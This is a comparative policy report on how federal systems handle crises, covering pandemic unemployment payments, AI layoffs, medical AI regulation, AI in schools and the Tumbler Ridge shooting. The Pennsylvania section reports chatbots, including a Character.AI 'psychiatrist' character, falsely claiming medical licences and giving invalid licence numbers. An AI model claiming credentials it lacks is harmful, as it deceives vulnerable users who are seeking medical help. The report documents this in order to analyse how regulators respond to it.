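| Period | First payments made on time | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| Department's standard | 87% | All |
| April 2020 – September 2021 | 70% (51–81% by quarter) | Six audited states |
| October 2021 – September 2022 | 61.2% | National |
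| October 2022 – September 2023 | 69.1% | National |

The six-state figures come from the DOL Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024) and the national ones from the Labor Department's *Building Resilience* (2025). They are not strictly comparable, because the auditors chose the six states partly for their risks. Nationally, new claims had fallen back to about their pre-surge level by 2022, but states were still paying late, so the number of claims cannot fully explain the delays.

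Paying benefits quickly also led to fraud. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits. The Labor Department thinks the estimate is too high, but GAO stands by it. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraud and recovered $1.2 billion.

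Divided responsibility probably made the fraud easier. PUA let applicants vouch for their own eligibility, and the inspector general found that 20 of 50 states had not carried out all the required checks against other records. A criminal could also file under the same stolen name in several states, and each state would see only one ordinary claim. The states have a shared database for catching this, but taking part is voluntary. States also had a weak incentive to check PUA claims, because the national government bore the losses.

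### Canada, Germany and India

Canada, like the United States, first faced more unemployment claims than its old computer system could have processed in time. About 500,000 people applied for Employment Insurance in the third week of March 2020, compared with 27,000 in the same week a year earlier. The national government therefore created a separate program, the Canada Emergency Response Benefit, which Parliament passed on 25 March and which opened on 6 April. It paid a flat $2,000 for four weeks to people who stated that they had lost their income because of COVID-19 and had earned at least $5,000 in the past year. Most applicants with direct deposit had the money within about a week.

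No province had to agree to the benefit or build anything to deliver it, but provinces decided how it affected recipients who were also on social assistance. British Columbia let them keep the whole benefit, while several other provinces deducted it from their assistance.

Canada's benefit also involved a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The national Auditor General reported in 2022 that $4.6 billion in pandemic support had gone to ineligible people and that at least $27.4 billion more needed investigating. These sums cover several programs worth about $211 billion, including a wage subsidy for employers. If most of the payments needing investigation proved wrong, the share would be similar to GAO's estimate for the United States. Having one government in charge therefore does not seem to prevent improper payments when applicants only have to declare that they are eligible.

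Germany had less need for a new scheme because it already had a short-time work programme. Under the programme, a company cuts hours instead of dismissing people, and the Federal Employment Agency covers 60% of the lost net pay, or 67% for parents. Parliament relaxed the rules on 13 March 2020, and the government backdated the changes to 1 March. About 6 million people were on short time in April. Employers paid the money on the usual payday and claimed it back, so workers did not have to wait while the agency cleared its backlog.

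Self-employed Germans depended on grants that the national government funded and the states paid out. North Rhine-Westphalia opened applications on 27 March and suspended payments on 9 April, after criminals set up fake copies of its website to collect applicants' details. This division of work did not slow the first payments, but each state had to defend its own website.

India's national government announced help on 26 March, two days into the lockdown. From 3 April it began sending 500 rupees a month to about 200 million women, using bank accounts it had promoted for years. Food was harder to deliver. The national government supplies most subsidised grain, but a family's ration card usually worked only at a shop in its home state. A bricklayer from Bihar stranded in Mumbai was therefore entitled to cheap grain, but at a shop in Bihar more than 1,500 kilometres away. State welfare funds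 for building workers also missed many migrants, because they paid only people registered in that state.

In mid-May 2020, India's national government offered free grain to 80 million migrants without usable ration cards and asked the states to find them. By the end of August, the states had distributed only about a third of the grain set aside. Although the national government granted the entitlement, the records were kept locally. Ration cards that work anywhere in the country already existed in some states in 2020 but reached the last one, Assam, only in June 2022, more than two years after the lockdown.

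| Programme | Law or announcement | Start | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US one-off $1,200 payments, paid by the national tax agency | 27 March | About 11 April | 15 |
| US Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, paid by states | 27 March | About 4 May, on average | 38 |
| Canada Emergency Response Benefit, paid nationally | 25 March | 6 April (applications) | 12 |
| India, cash to women's accounts, paid nationally | 26 March | 3 April | 8 |

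### How much of the delay came from divided power?

The first two rows of the table are the closest thing to an experiment in 2020, because one act created both payments on the same day. The tax agency had paid more than 80 million people by mid-April, before most states had started PUA. But its job was easier, because it already had people's income and bank details and did not have to ask whether they had lost work. Some of the 23-day difference would therefore have existed even if a national agency had run PUA.

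Within two days, 53 of the 59 states and territories that the act treats as states had signed up to all three programmes.

Old computers account for part of the delay. On average, states that had finished modernising their systems started PUA 8 days sooner than states still planning to, which is about a fifth of the average delay. They started the extra weeks of benefits 15 days sooner, nearly a third of the average delay. Modernised states may also have been better run in other ways, so the effect of the computers could be smaller. Modernisation made no difference to how soon states started paying the $600 supplement. Congress had chosen a flat $600 partly because many state systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage.

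The staffing shortage is harder to separate from federalism. The 12 states that the inspector general examined closely had an average of 816 full-time staff working on unemployment insurance before the act. By the end of July they averaged 1,539, plus another 1,444 on contract. Training that many people remotely took weeks. The shortage began earlier, because the national government ties its grants for running the system to the number of claims. According to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, those grants fell from about $3.2 billion in 2010 to $2.5 billion in 2019 as unemployment fell. A single national agency with a budget set the same way would also have been short of staff. But the American system has a jurisdictional gap as well, because the national government sets most of the budget while the states run the system. Labor Department officials told the auditors that they had no authority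 to direct how states spent the grants.

The harm from divided power was clearest in the rules for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA). The Labor Department was still writing them while the states were building the programme. It issued 20 pieces of guidance in about four months, and state officials complained that new guidance reopened questions they had thought settled. Each state also wrote its own software, although state officials said they would have liked a common script from the department to adapt. A single agency would still have had to interpret a hastily written law, but it would have built only one system.

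So old computers perhaps accounted for a week of the 38 days, and little of the rest can be confidently attributed to any one cause. Thin staffing and the need for each state to build its own program overlapped, since a state with few programmers suffers most from having to write its own. The computer problem did not depend on divided power, because Canada's national Employment Insurance system was also too old for the job. Canada saved time because its national government could replace that system with something simpler without asking anyone.

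### How AI layoffs would differ from 2020

Even fast AI layoffs would probably put less strain on the claims system than the pandemic did. If companies dismissed 5% of workers within six months, about 8 million Americans would lose their jobs. If all of them claimed benefits and the layoffs came evenly, that would add about 300,000 claims a week to the usual 200,000 or so. The total would be about two and a half times normal, a little below the worst weeks of 2009. In the six states GAO studied, claims in the spring of 2020 were between 10 and almost 25 times as high as a year earlier. A state that kept a trained reserve could cope with the smaller surge. But if companies waited for a recession, the AI layoffs would add to the recession's other layoffs.

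The losses would also be uneven. Lockdowns closed whole sectors at once, but AI might eliminate a city's customer-service jobs while its hospitals are still short of staff. American states pay extended unemployment benefits when the state's unemployment rate passes a set level, so a call-centre worker could run out of money in a state where most other people have jobs, and Congress would have less reason to act than it had in March 2020.

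The young people in the Stanford data face a different problem. Someone who never gets a first job receives no layoff notice and has too little work history for unemployment insurance in any of the four countries. In Canada, that person would depend on provincial social assistance. In much of the United States, an adult without children can get little beyond food aid. Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) did cover people with limited work history, but states had to build that program from scratch. If AI keeps affecting jobs mainly by reducing hiring, faster unemployment payments won't help the group hit hardest so far.

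Employers usually decide whether to attribute a layoff to AI, whereas the cause of restaurant layoffs in April 2020 was not in dispute. The collapse in AI-attributed cuts between May and October 2026 suggests how easily the label can change. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program, offered retraining and longer income support to people who lost jobs because of foreign trade, but workers first had to petition the Labor Department, which investigated each case. Congress let the program lapse for new applicants in 2022. A benefit only for workers who lose jobs because of AI would need similar investigations, with less evidence than in trade cases, where imports leave customs records. Paying everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would be quicker but more expensive.

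Finally, the jobs may not come back. German short-time work covers only temporary losses of work, so the programme that performed best in 2020 would mostly not apply. Two other German programmes fit better. One pays similar benefits for up to a year to people whose jobs have gone for good, while they look for work and train in a special company. The other, introduced in April 2024, replaces part of workers' pay while companies retrain staff whose work is changing, if the employer and the workers' representatives have an agreement. Negotiating that agreement takes time but doesn't require another government's involvement.

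People who lose their jobs to AI may also need help for longer. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports Goldman's findings that workers aged 35 and over were being hit hardest and that finding a new job was taking about five weeks longer. In Florida, five weeks is almost half of the normal benefit period. For these workers, having a training place ready before the money ends would matter more than getting the first payment quickly. In Canada and the United States, that place depends on a province or a local board that had no part in paying the benefit.

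## Who acts when medical AI or a health chatbot harms patients?

Suppose 400 hospitals in one country use an AI tool that reads patients' records and recommends drug doses. After an overnight update by the manufacturer, it starts recommending too much blood thinner for people with weak kidneys. Any hospital can stop using the tool that day without government permission. But protecting the other 399 requires someone to connect patients' bleeding to the software and tell a body that can act nationwide.

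| | Who clears the product | Who oversees clinicians | Who runs hospitals | Who receives the incident report | Who can withdraw the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National regulator (FDA) | State medical boards | Mostly nonprofits, companies, states and local governments | FDA, the manufacturer or both | Manufacturer, or FDA by order |
| Canada | Health Canada | Provincial colleges | Provincial health authorities and nonprofit boards | Health Canada | Manufacturer, or Health Canada by order |
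| Germany | A private certifier under EU law | Länder and their medical chambers | Towns, churches, companies and Länder | National device institute (BfArM) | Manufacturer, BfArM or Land authorities |
| India | National regulator for higher-risk and imported devices, states for the rest | State medical councils | States and private owners | Licensing authority or national monitoring programme | Manufacturer, licensing authority, or national government by a ban |

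### One faulty update in four federations

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) might never have examined the faulty update. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get planned changes approved in advance and then make them without a new application. If a patient dies, the hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It reports a serious injury only to the manufacturer, which normally has another 30 days to tell the FDA, or 5 working days if the danger calls for urgent action. The FDA can order a recall, but it nearly always relies on the manufacturer to recall the product voluntarily. State medical boards can discipline a doctor who followed bad advice, but they cannot recall the software.

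These duties apply only if the tool is legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded from that category some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis for its recommendations themselves. Hundreds of American hospitals used a tool from the records company Epic, supplied without FDA clearance, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's hospital had research staff who could check the tool, and in 2021 they reported that it had missed two-thirds of the hospital's sepsis patients.

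Health Canada licenses all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Since December 2019, hospitals have had to report serious device incidents to it within 30 days, even though hospitals are a provincial responsibility. Manufacturers must report within 10 days if a patient died or their health seriously deteriorated. The federal health minister can order a recall when a product poses a serious or imminent risk. A province could tell all its hospitals to switch off a harmful AI tool on the same day, but the incident reports go to Health Canada, so the province depends on Health Canada or its own hospitals to learn of the problem.

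Germany leaves the first check of medical devices to private certifiers under EU law. The Länder (states) run a joint agency that approves the German certifiers, but a certificate from another EU country is equally valid. Hospitals must report serious incidents without delay to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). Manufacturers have up to 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Until May 2021, the institute assessed the risk and left any order to the Land authorities. It can now order measures against dangerous devices itself, while the Länder still inspect the hospitals.

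In India, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation licenses higher-risk devices and all imported ones, and state authorities license lower-risk devices made in the country. If Karnataka had licensed the dosing tool as a lower-risk device, its regulator would be responsible for a product that hospitals in all 28 states use. Manufacturers must report unexpected serious events within 15 days, but hospitals' reports to the national monitoring programme are largely voluntary. The national government can ban a device nationwide.

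For a tool that counts as a device, each country has a national authority that can protect everyone at once. Finding out about the harm takes longer. In the United States, the reporting deadlines for a serious injury add up to about 44 days, and they start only once someone suspects the tool. If each of the 400 hospitals overdosed one patient a week, about 2,500 patients would be harmed in that time. A manufacturer that took the first report seriously could undo the update within hours.

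### How health data travelled during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canada's national public health agency asked provinces and territories to send a form on each case within 24 hours. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Pandemic Preparedness, Surveillance, and Border Control Measures* (2021), the agency received the form on time for only 4% of cases from February to June 2020. By July it had 99% of the expected forms, but much of the information was missing, and many gaps remained in November.

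The auditors had been warning about this for two decades. In 1999 they found that the lack of common standards and reporting procedures was holding back national disease data. In 2002 they found that agreements with the provinces were still mostly missing, and in 2008 they recommended them again. A data-sharing agreement was in force across the country by 2016, but it set no deadlines for sending data, and the governments had not approved the annex listing the basic facts to report on each case. The governments had planned an exercise for 2020 to test data sharing, but the pandemic began before it could take place.

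Divided power explains only part of this. The national agency had known for more than ten years that its computer systems were inadequate, and it had not finished the health data regulations it began drafting in 2009. Provinces also had trouble managing their own data. But a national health service with its own hospitals would not have needed thirteen governments to agree on what a case report should contain.

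The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had similar problems. State law decides which diseases doctors and laboratories must report, and states pass the information to the CDC voluntarily. In the CDC's early analysis of 122,653 COVID-19 cases reported by 28 March 2020, only 5.8% included information on patients' underlying conditions, which doctors needed to tell who was most at risk.

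The federal government got better data by bypassing the states. The CARES Act required laboratories to report test results, and later in 2020 the government made daily reporting a condition of hospitals' Medicare and Medicaid funding. The laboratory requirement ended with the public health emergency in May 2023.

Under Canada's medical device rule, hospitals likewise report directly to Health Canada. For the dosing tool, this avoids the step that failed in 2020. The rule helps less with harm outside hospitals because it does not cover family doctors' offices, where a faulty tool could affect many more people.

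### Utah lets AI prescribe

States regulate doctors and the federal government regulates medical products, a split that becomes awkward when an AI system does a doctor's work. Utah has gone furthest in testing this. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for an individual company for up to 12 months and extend the waiver up to twice, for 12 months each time. The agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the waiver agreement.

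The first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in October 2025. Its AI system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covered 192 drugs, according to a commentary by the law professor Michelle Mello described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctors were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out and the next 1,000 afterwards.

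On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. That answer was reasonable for the first phase, but it does not address the later phases, in which the system sends renewals to the pharmacy before any doctor has seen them. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that Doctronic, in its own submissions, rated incidents so far between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

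If a fraction *p* of renewals is dangerous, the chance that doctors see at least one in the first *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, checking 250 would give a 22% chance of seeing one, and checking 1,250 would give a 71% chance. Utah has since tightened the rule, and each group of medications must now reach 250 renewals before it can advance. These probabilities assume that the system stays the same, and earlier checks cannot catch an error that a later update introduces.

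Utah's acne pilot with the company Nolla Health lets an AI system issue initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported the approval on 5 October and a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. Oversight loosens in three stages, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe those stages differently.

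| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for up to 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | Prescriptions for 500 patients go out first, and a doctor reviews them daily | Weekly review afterwards, once doctors and AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no mandatory stop |
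| 3 | Weekly review of a sample | Monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions |

The difference matters most in the last stage. If ten dangerous prescriptions went out in a month, a random 10% sample would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Patients may notice first, though, and Utah requires companies in these pilots to report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. Once a report is made, the AI must immediately stop prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to approving every prescription. This is far faster than the national rules for devices require, but the report goes to Utah's regulators. If a company ran the same system in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have similar programmes, regulators there would need to be told too.

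Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the acne system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review, and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe. If the FDA decided that the system needed its permission, Utah's agreement would be no defence. Utah's office acknowledges that its pilots do not affect the FDA's powers. Patients can still sue, but Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Mello as saying that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind the AI is legally responsible for the AI's mistakes.

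### Chatbots that are not medical devices

Device law in all four federations depends heavily on what the manufacturer says its product is for. A company that sells a general assistant and tells users to see a doctor will usually fall outside that law, even if many people ask the assistant about symptoms such as chest pain. Most of the table at the start of this section does not apply to such a chatbot, because no regulator cleared it for medical use, there is no clinician to discipline, and no hospital has a duty to report what it told someone at home.

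Patients can sue after they are harmed. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Such a case might eventually change how a company designs its product, but it can't protect other users in the meantime.

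The FDA could try to treat more chatbots as devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that federal health officials are weighing rules for devices built on generative AI, and that some lawyers doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. A chatbot that diagnoses a patient is arguably both a product and an unlicensed practitioner, and states have regulated practitioners for more than a century.

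Several states have used that power for therapy. In 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and barred therapists from letting AI talk to clients in their place. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' personal information. All three laws took effect between May and August 2025, so these states acted quickly once they had decided to. But each law protects only that state's residents. At least one therapy app, Ash, responded to the Illinois law by closing its service to people there while still operating elsewhere.

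Pennsylvania used a much older kind of law. A state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by 17 April 2026.

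Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026 for unlawful practice of medicine (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). Under the state's Medical Practice Act, a court can stop unlicensed practice without proof of injury, so the state did not have to wait for a patient to be harmed. It also sought a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*. Character.AI has shown users notices that its characters are not real people. The court would have to decide whether such notices matter when a character claims to have a medical licence, and whether a company practises medicine through a character that a user wrote.

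The state sued about three months after the task force behind the suit started work in February. But a lawsuit reaches one company at a time. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that a month after the suit, chatbots on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter asked.

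Character.AI's owner then filed for bankruptcy. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general asked for user protections in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They warned that the company's limits on what minors can do were voluntary, and that a new owner could remove them.

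## Who acts when AI disrupts schools?

In all four federations, constituent units or local authorities run most public schools. Two AI problems have moved especially fast there. Pupils can use chatbots to do their coursework, and they can use AI to make sexual fake images of their classmates.

### How far both problems have spread

The best recent figures are from the United States. In *More Students Use AI for Homework*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) found that the share of pupils using AI for homework rose between May and December 2025 from 49% to 63% in high schools and from 30% to 46% in middle schools. Only about one pupil in three said their school had a schoolwide rule on the subject, according to the trade publication K-12 Dive.

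Students can use AI to check a sum or to write an essay they hand in as their own. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, asked 1,458 American teenagers how much of their schoolwork they did with a chatbot's help. One in ten said all or most of it, and 45% said none. The survey also found that 59% thought pupils at their school regularly cheated with AI, though this figure measures only their perceptions of other pupils.

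The widest recent survey on fake images is Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), which questioned 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 8% had made sexual content with AI and 13% knew someone who had. Some of that content shows celebrities, but 63% of those who had made it or knew someone who had said it depicted themselves or people they knew. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes* describes an Iowa case in which boys used an "undressing" website on about 50 classmates, and one of the girls eventually switched to online school. In Germany, n-tv's *Wenn KI-Nacktbilder im Klassenchat landen* (2026) describes AI-made nude pictures circulating in school chats.

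### Who can change exams and coursework

| | Who sets the main exams | Main AI guidance | Does it bind schools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Provinces and teachers | Provincial guides, such as British Columbia's and Québec's (2024) | Mostly no |
| United States | Teachers, states and private exam bodies | Federal letter on grant money (July 2025); guidance from 35 states by August 2026 | Mostly no; Tennessee and Ohio require each district to have a policy |
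| Germany | Länder | Recommendations of the education ministers' conference (October 2024) | Only once a Land adopts them |
| India | National and state exam boards | National board's ban on ChatGPT in its exams (February 2023) | Yes, for that board's candidates |

Canada has no federal education ministry. Provincial ministers meet in the Council of Ministers of Education, which cannot make rules for any province. British Columbia's guide leaves the choice of AI tools to school districts, but provinces control how much coursework counts. In Alberta's main final-year subjects, a provincial exam makes up 30% of the mark and teachers award the other 70%, partly for work pupils may do at home.

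In the United States, Congress has barred the Department of Education from controlling what schools teach. The department's July 2025 letter explains how districts may spend federal grants on AI. Tennessee in 2024 and Ohio in 2025 passed laws requiring every district to adopt an AI policy, but the policy can be strict or lax.

Germany's education ministers have coordinated through a standing conference since 1948. Their 2024 recommendations on AI cover teaching, exams, teacher training and equal access. Each Land must put them into its own rules, as with the premiers' pandemic agreements. The EU's AI Act will also bind schools that use AI to grade exams, once its postponed duties for high-risk systems take effect.

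India's exam boards can act fastest. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), the main national board, barred ChatGPT from its exam halls less than three months after the chatbot's release. Written exams carry 80 of the 100 marks in most of its class 10 subjects, so using a chatbot at home can affect at most a fifth of the result. But only about 30,000 of India's 1.5 million schools belong to the board, and most pupils sit state exams.

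### What a school owes the victim of a fake image

Making such a picture of a child is often a crime, but the girl in it and the boy who made it may sit in the same classroom the next morning. The school has to decide whom to move, whom to tell and how to help the girl get it taken down. A principal can do most of this the same day without asking any government.

Schools' legal duty to respond varies by jurisdiction. American schools that take federal money must respond to sexual harassment under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. The current rules cover harassment within a school's own programmes, which may leave out a picture that a pupil made at home and shared by phone. In January 2025, a federal court struck down a 2024 revision whose official explanation named AI-generated images. In Ontario, principals must consider suspending a pupil for bullying outside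 school if it affects the school's climate. India requires anyone, including teachers, who learns of a sexual offence against a child to report it.

Schools have used these powers unevenly. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nude images of more than 30 girls, and the school temporarily suspended one boy. A Louisiana middle school expelled a victim for starting a fight with the boy she accused.

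Schools often do more to punish pupils who share sexual deepfakes than to help the victims. In a survey by the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, 71% of teachers said that pupils caught sharing such images were referred to police, expelled or suspended for more than three days, K-12 Dive reports. The center's *In Deep Trouble* (2024) found that schools offered victims little counselling or help with removing images. Many educators still know little about the risk, according to survey data reported in Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026).

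Victims may also never tell the school. Only 13% of teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey would feel comfortable discussing disturbing AI content with a teacher or counsellor. A San Francisco Chronicle column describes a Californian district that adopted a formal AI policy in January 2026 and blocks deepfake websites on its Wi-Fi. Yet a bathroom placard there on reporting harassment mentions "computer-generated images of a sexual nature" only in the ninth of twelve examples, and never uses the word "deepfake".

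The delay in these cases comes mainly from poor preparation. A state or province could shorten it by writing one procedure for all its schools.

### Germany's DigitalPakt: five billion euros, slowly

The effect of divided power is easier to measure when schools need money. In October 2016 Germany's federal education ministry proposed paying for Wi-Fi, digital blackboards and learning platforms in schools. But the constitution let the national government fund school buildings and equipment only in financially weak towns, according to the ministry's progress report, *Fortschrittsbericht DigitalPakt Schule 2019–2022*. Funding schools elsewhere required an amendment to Article 104c. The Länder (states) blocked a first version in December 2018 because it would have made them match more federal money in future programmes. The amendment took effect on 4 April 2019, and the DigitalPakt Schule (digital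 pact for schools) began on 17 May, 31 months after the proposal.

The national government offered €5 billion over five years, and the Länder and local school authorities added more than €550 million. Each Land then had to write its own funding rules, and the last finished only around the end of 2020. A school drew up a plan for using the technology, its town or other owner applied for funding, and the Land checked the application. Federal money was paid out only when bills came due.

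The tables in Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des DigitalPakts Schule*, a government reply to members of parliament, show that the Länder had reported approving 309 applications by the end of 2019. Berlin and Bremen, city-states with little or no separate town government between the Land and the school, accounted for 215 of them. The counts only hint that removing a layer of government saves time, because they don't show how large each project was. On 13 March 2020, days before schools closed, *Digitalisierung der Schulen geht schleppend voran* (2020), from the digital industry association Bitkom, reported that four Länder had still approved nothing.

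| Date | Approved, of the €5 billion | Paid out, of the €5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | About €125 million (2.5%) | – |
| 31 December 2020 | €743 million (15%) | About €112 million (2%) |
| 30 June 2021 | €1,402 million (28%) | €189 million (4%) |
| 31 December 2021 | 47% | – |
| Spring 2024 | 97% | – |

The June 2020 figure comes from a magazine's survey of the Länder. The next row is based on the Bundesregierung's *Mittel aus dem DigitalPakt Schule für Sachsen−Anhalt* (2021), which gives one Land's payments and its share of the total. The mid-2021 figures come from the BMBF's *Übersicht* (2021). Approvals are a better measure of progress than payments, because towns claim the money only after the work is done.

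Approvals rose from about €10 million a month until June 2020 to about €95 million a month in the rest of that year. School closures explain part of the increase, because the national government let towns start buying before their paperwork was complete and relaxed the rules for purchases that made up for closed schools. But applications would have risen anyway as more Länder finished their rules.

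A better test is the emergency programme for pupils' laptops, which involved the same Länder and relied on the same article of the constitution as the main programme. It took effect on 4 July 2020, almost sixteen weeks after schools began to close, and by 30 June 2021 the Länder had drawn 94.1% of its €500 million. The main programme had paid out 4% after two years. Buying laptops is easier than installing cabling, and the emergency money came with far lighter rules. Divided responsibility therefore did not prevent quick spending when each level of government had little to check.

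Funding was delayed again where a Land still had to write rules for it. The national government and the Länder agreed on €500 million for technical support in November 2020 and another €500 million for teachers' laptops in January 2021. Lower Saxony published its rules for both on 23 June 2021, according to Stadt Braunschweig, a city waiting to apply. By the end of that month, the sixteen Länder had drawn a total of €8,799.70 of the technical support money.

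The Länder eventually drew nearly all the money, €6.1 billion by the end of 2025, or 93% of the total including the three extra programmes, according to the DigitalPakt Schule. Applications for the main programme closed in spring 2024, but the Länder did not approve a successor, with up to €2.25 billion of federal money, until 18 December 2025, according to Bremer Senat's *DigitalPakt Schule 2.0* (2026). Bitkom (2026) urged the Länder to publish funding rules by April so that late rules would not delay the start again.

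### What the United States did in the same months

Congress could already fund schools through its spending power, without a constitutional amendment. The CARES Act included $13.2 billion for schools, and within four weeks the Department of Education was taking applications from states. States had to pass at least 90% on to districts, in proportion to each district's funding under an existing programme for poor pupils. Two more acts raised the total to about $190 billion by March 2021.

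The first round of American funding came to about $260 per public-school pupil, compared with about €45 per pupil from Germany's emergency laptop programme. American districts could also spend the money on almost anything connected with the pandemic, including staff, cleaning and tutoring.

By January 2021, American districts had drawn well under half of the first round of funding, a slower pace than Germany spent its laptop money in the first year. Many districts were still planning how to reopen, and they had until September 2022 to commit the funds. The United States was faster at the start because an existing formula and a clear spending power saved months of negotiation between governments.

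Neither programme funded a response to AI. But if schools suddenly needed supervised exam rooms or replacement software, a national government that wanted to pay for them would have to go through the same steps. Article 104c also covers investment in infrastructure much more readily than the salaries of extra exam supervisors.

### The case for local control

A teacher who has read a pupil's essays all year may notice when one sounds like someone else's work, and can ask the pupil to explain it. Local control also lets one district ban chatbots while another builds them into lessons, so others can compare the results.

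That comparison requires somebody to measure the results, and American schools are learning from very few of the thousands of AI trials they are running. Researchers at Stanford University's SCALE Initiative reviewed over 1,100 papers on AI in schools and found only 20 that evaluated effects on pupils or teachers, K-12 Dive reports. Those 20 suggest that tutoring tools that give hints work better than chatbots that give answers.

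Local choice also burdens some pupils and towns more than others. *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) describes a survey in which Black teenagers, and public-school pupils whose parents had no four-year degree, were more likely to use AI only to get answers. These pupils may depend most on a school to teach them better uses. Germany has a similar problem with money, because towns had to pay part of the cost of each DigitalPakt project. When asked about towns that could not afford their share, the national government replied that helping them was the Länder's job.

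For coursework, local control still seems better for now, since nobody yet knows which rule works best and a poor one can be changed next term. The case for local control is much weaker for fake images, because leaving some victims without help doesn't show other schools what works. A minimum standard that requires every school to name a person to contact, help remove the pictures and keep the victim in her classes would suit this problem. Provinces and Länder can set such a standard themselves. Congress could make it a condition of federal school funding, and India's Parliament could legislate for every state.

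### Which school problems need speed

A fake image needs a response within hours, because each forwarded copy makes removal harder. Faulty grading software needs a response within days, before marks reach universities or employers. As with the hospitals' dosing tool, one customer can decide to stop using the software, but other customers need a warning.

Changes to exams can wait until the next session. An exam board or education ministry that changes the balance of coursework and written papers halfway through the year would hurt pupils who had prepared under the old rules. A few months of consultation does less harm than a hurried change, provided the new rules are ready before the school year begins.

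Changing curricula, training teachers and installing equipment normally take years, and until March 2020 few people suffered much from the delay in bringing Wi-Fi to Germany's schools. Then schools closed within days, and teachers at schools the pact had not yet reached had to teach from home with whatever they had.

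## Who acts on threats, fake images and fraud that involve AI?

Canada's provinces run the police and Parliament writes the criminal law, so both levels of government have a stake when somebody describes violence to a chatbot. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old who had done so killed eight people and then herself in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### Tumbler Ridge, from the ban to the bill

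OpenAI had known about her account for roughly eight months. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the federal government that an automated system flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it in June 2025. The company did not tell the police, O'Leary wrote, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Some employees had wanted to alert them, according to Giansante in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*. OpenAI found the user's second account only after the police had named her. No law required the company to report any of this.

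The police knew her for other reasons. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, does most local policing in British Columbia under contract to the province. Its officers had visited her home several times after mental health calls and taken her to hospital under the Mental Health Act, a provincial law, DW reported. They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. According to Global News (2026), police had never seized the two guns they believe she used. A report from OpenAI would therefore have gone to a force that already knew the household, and no one can say whether officers would have acted differently.

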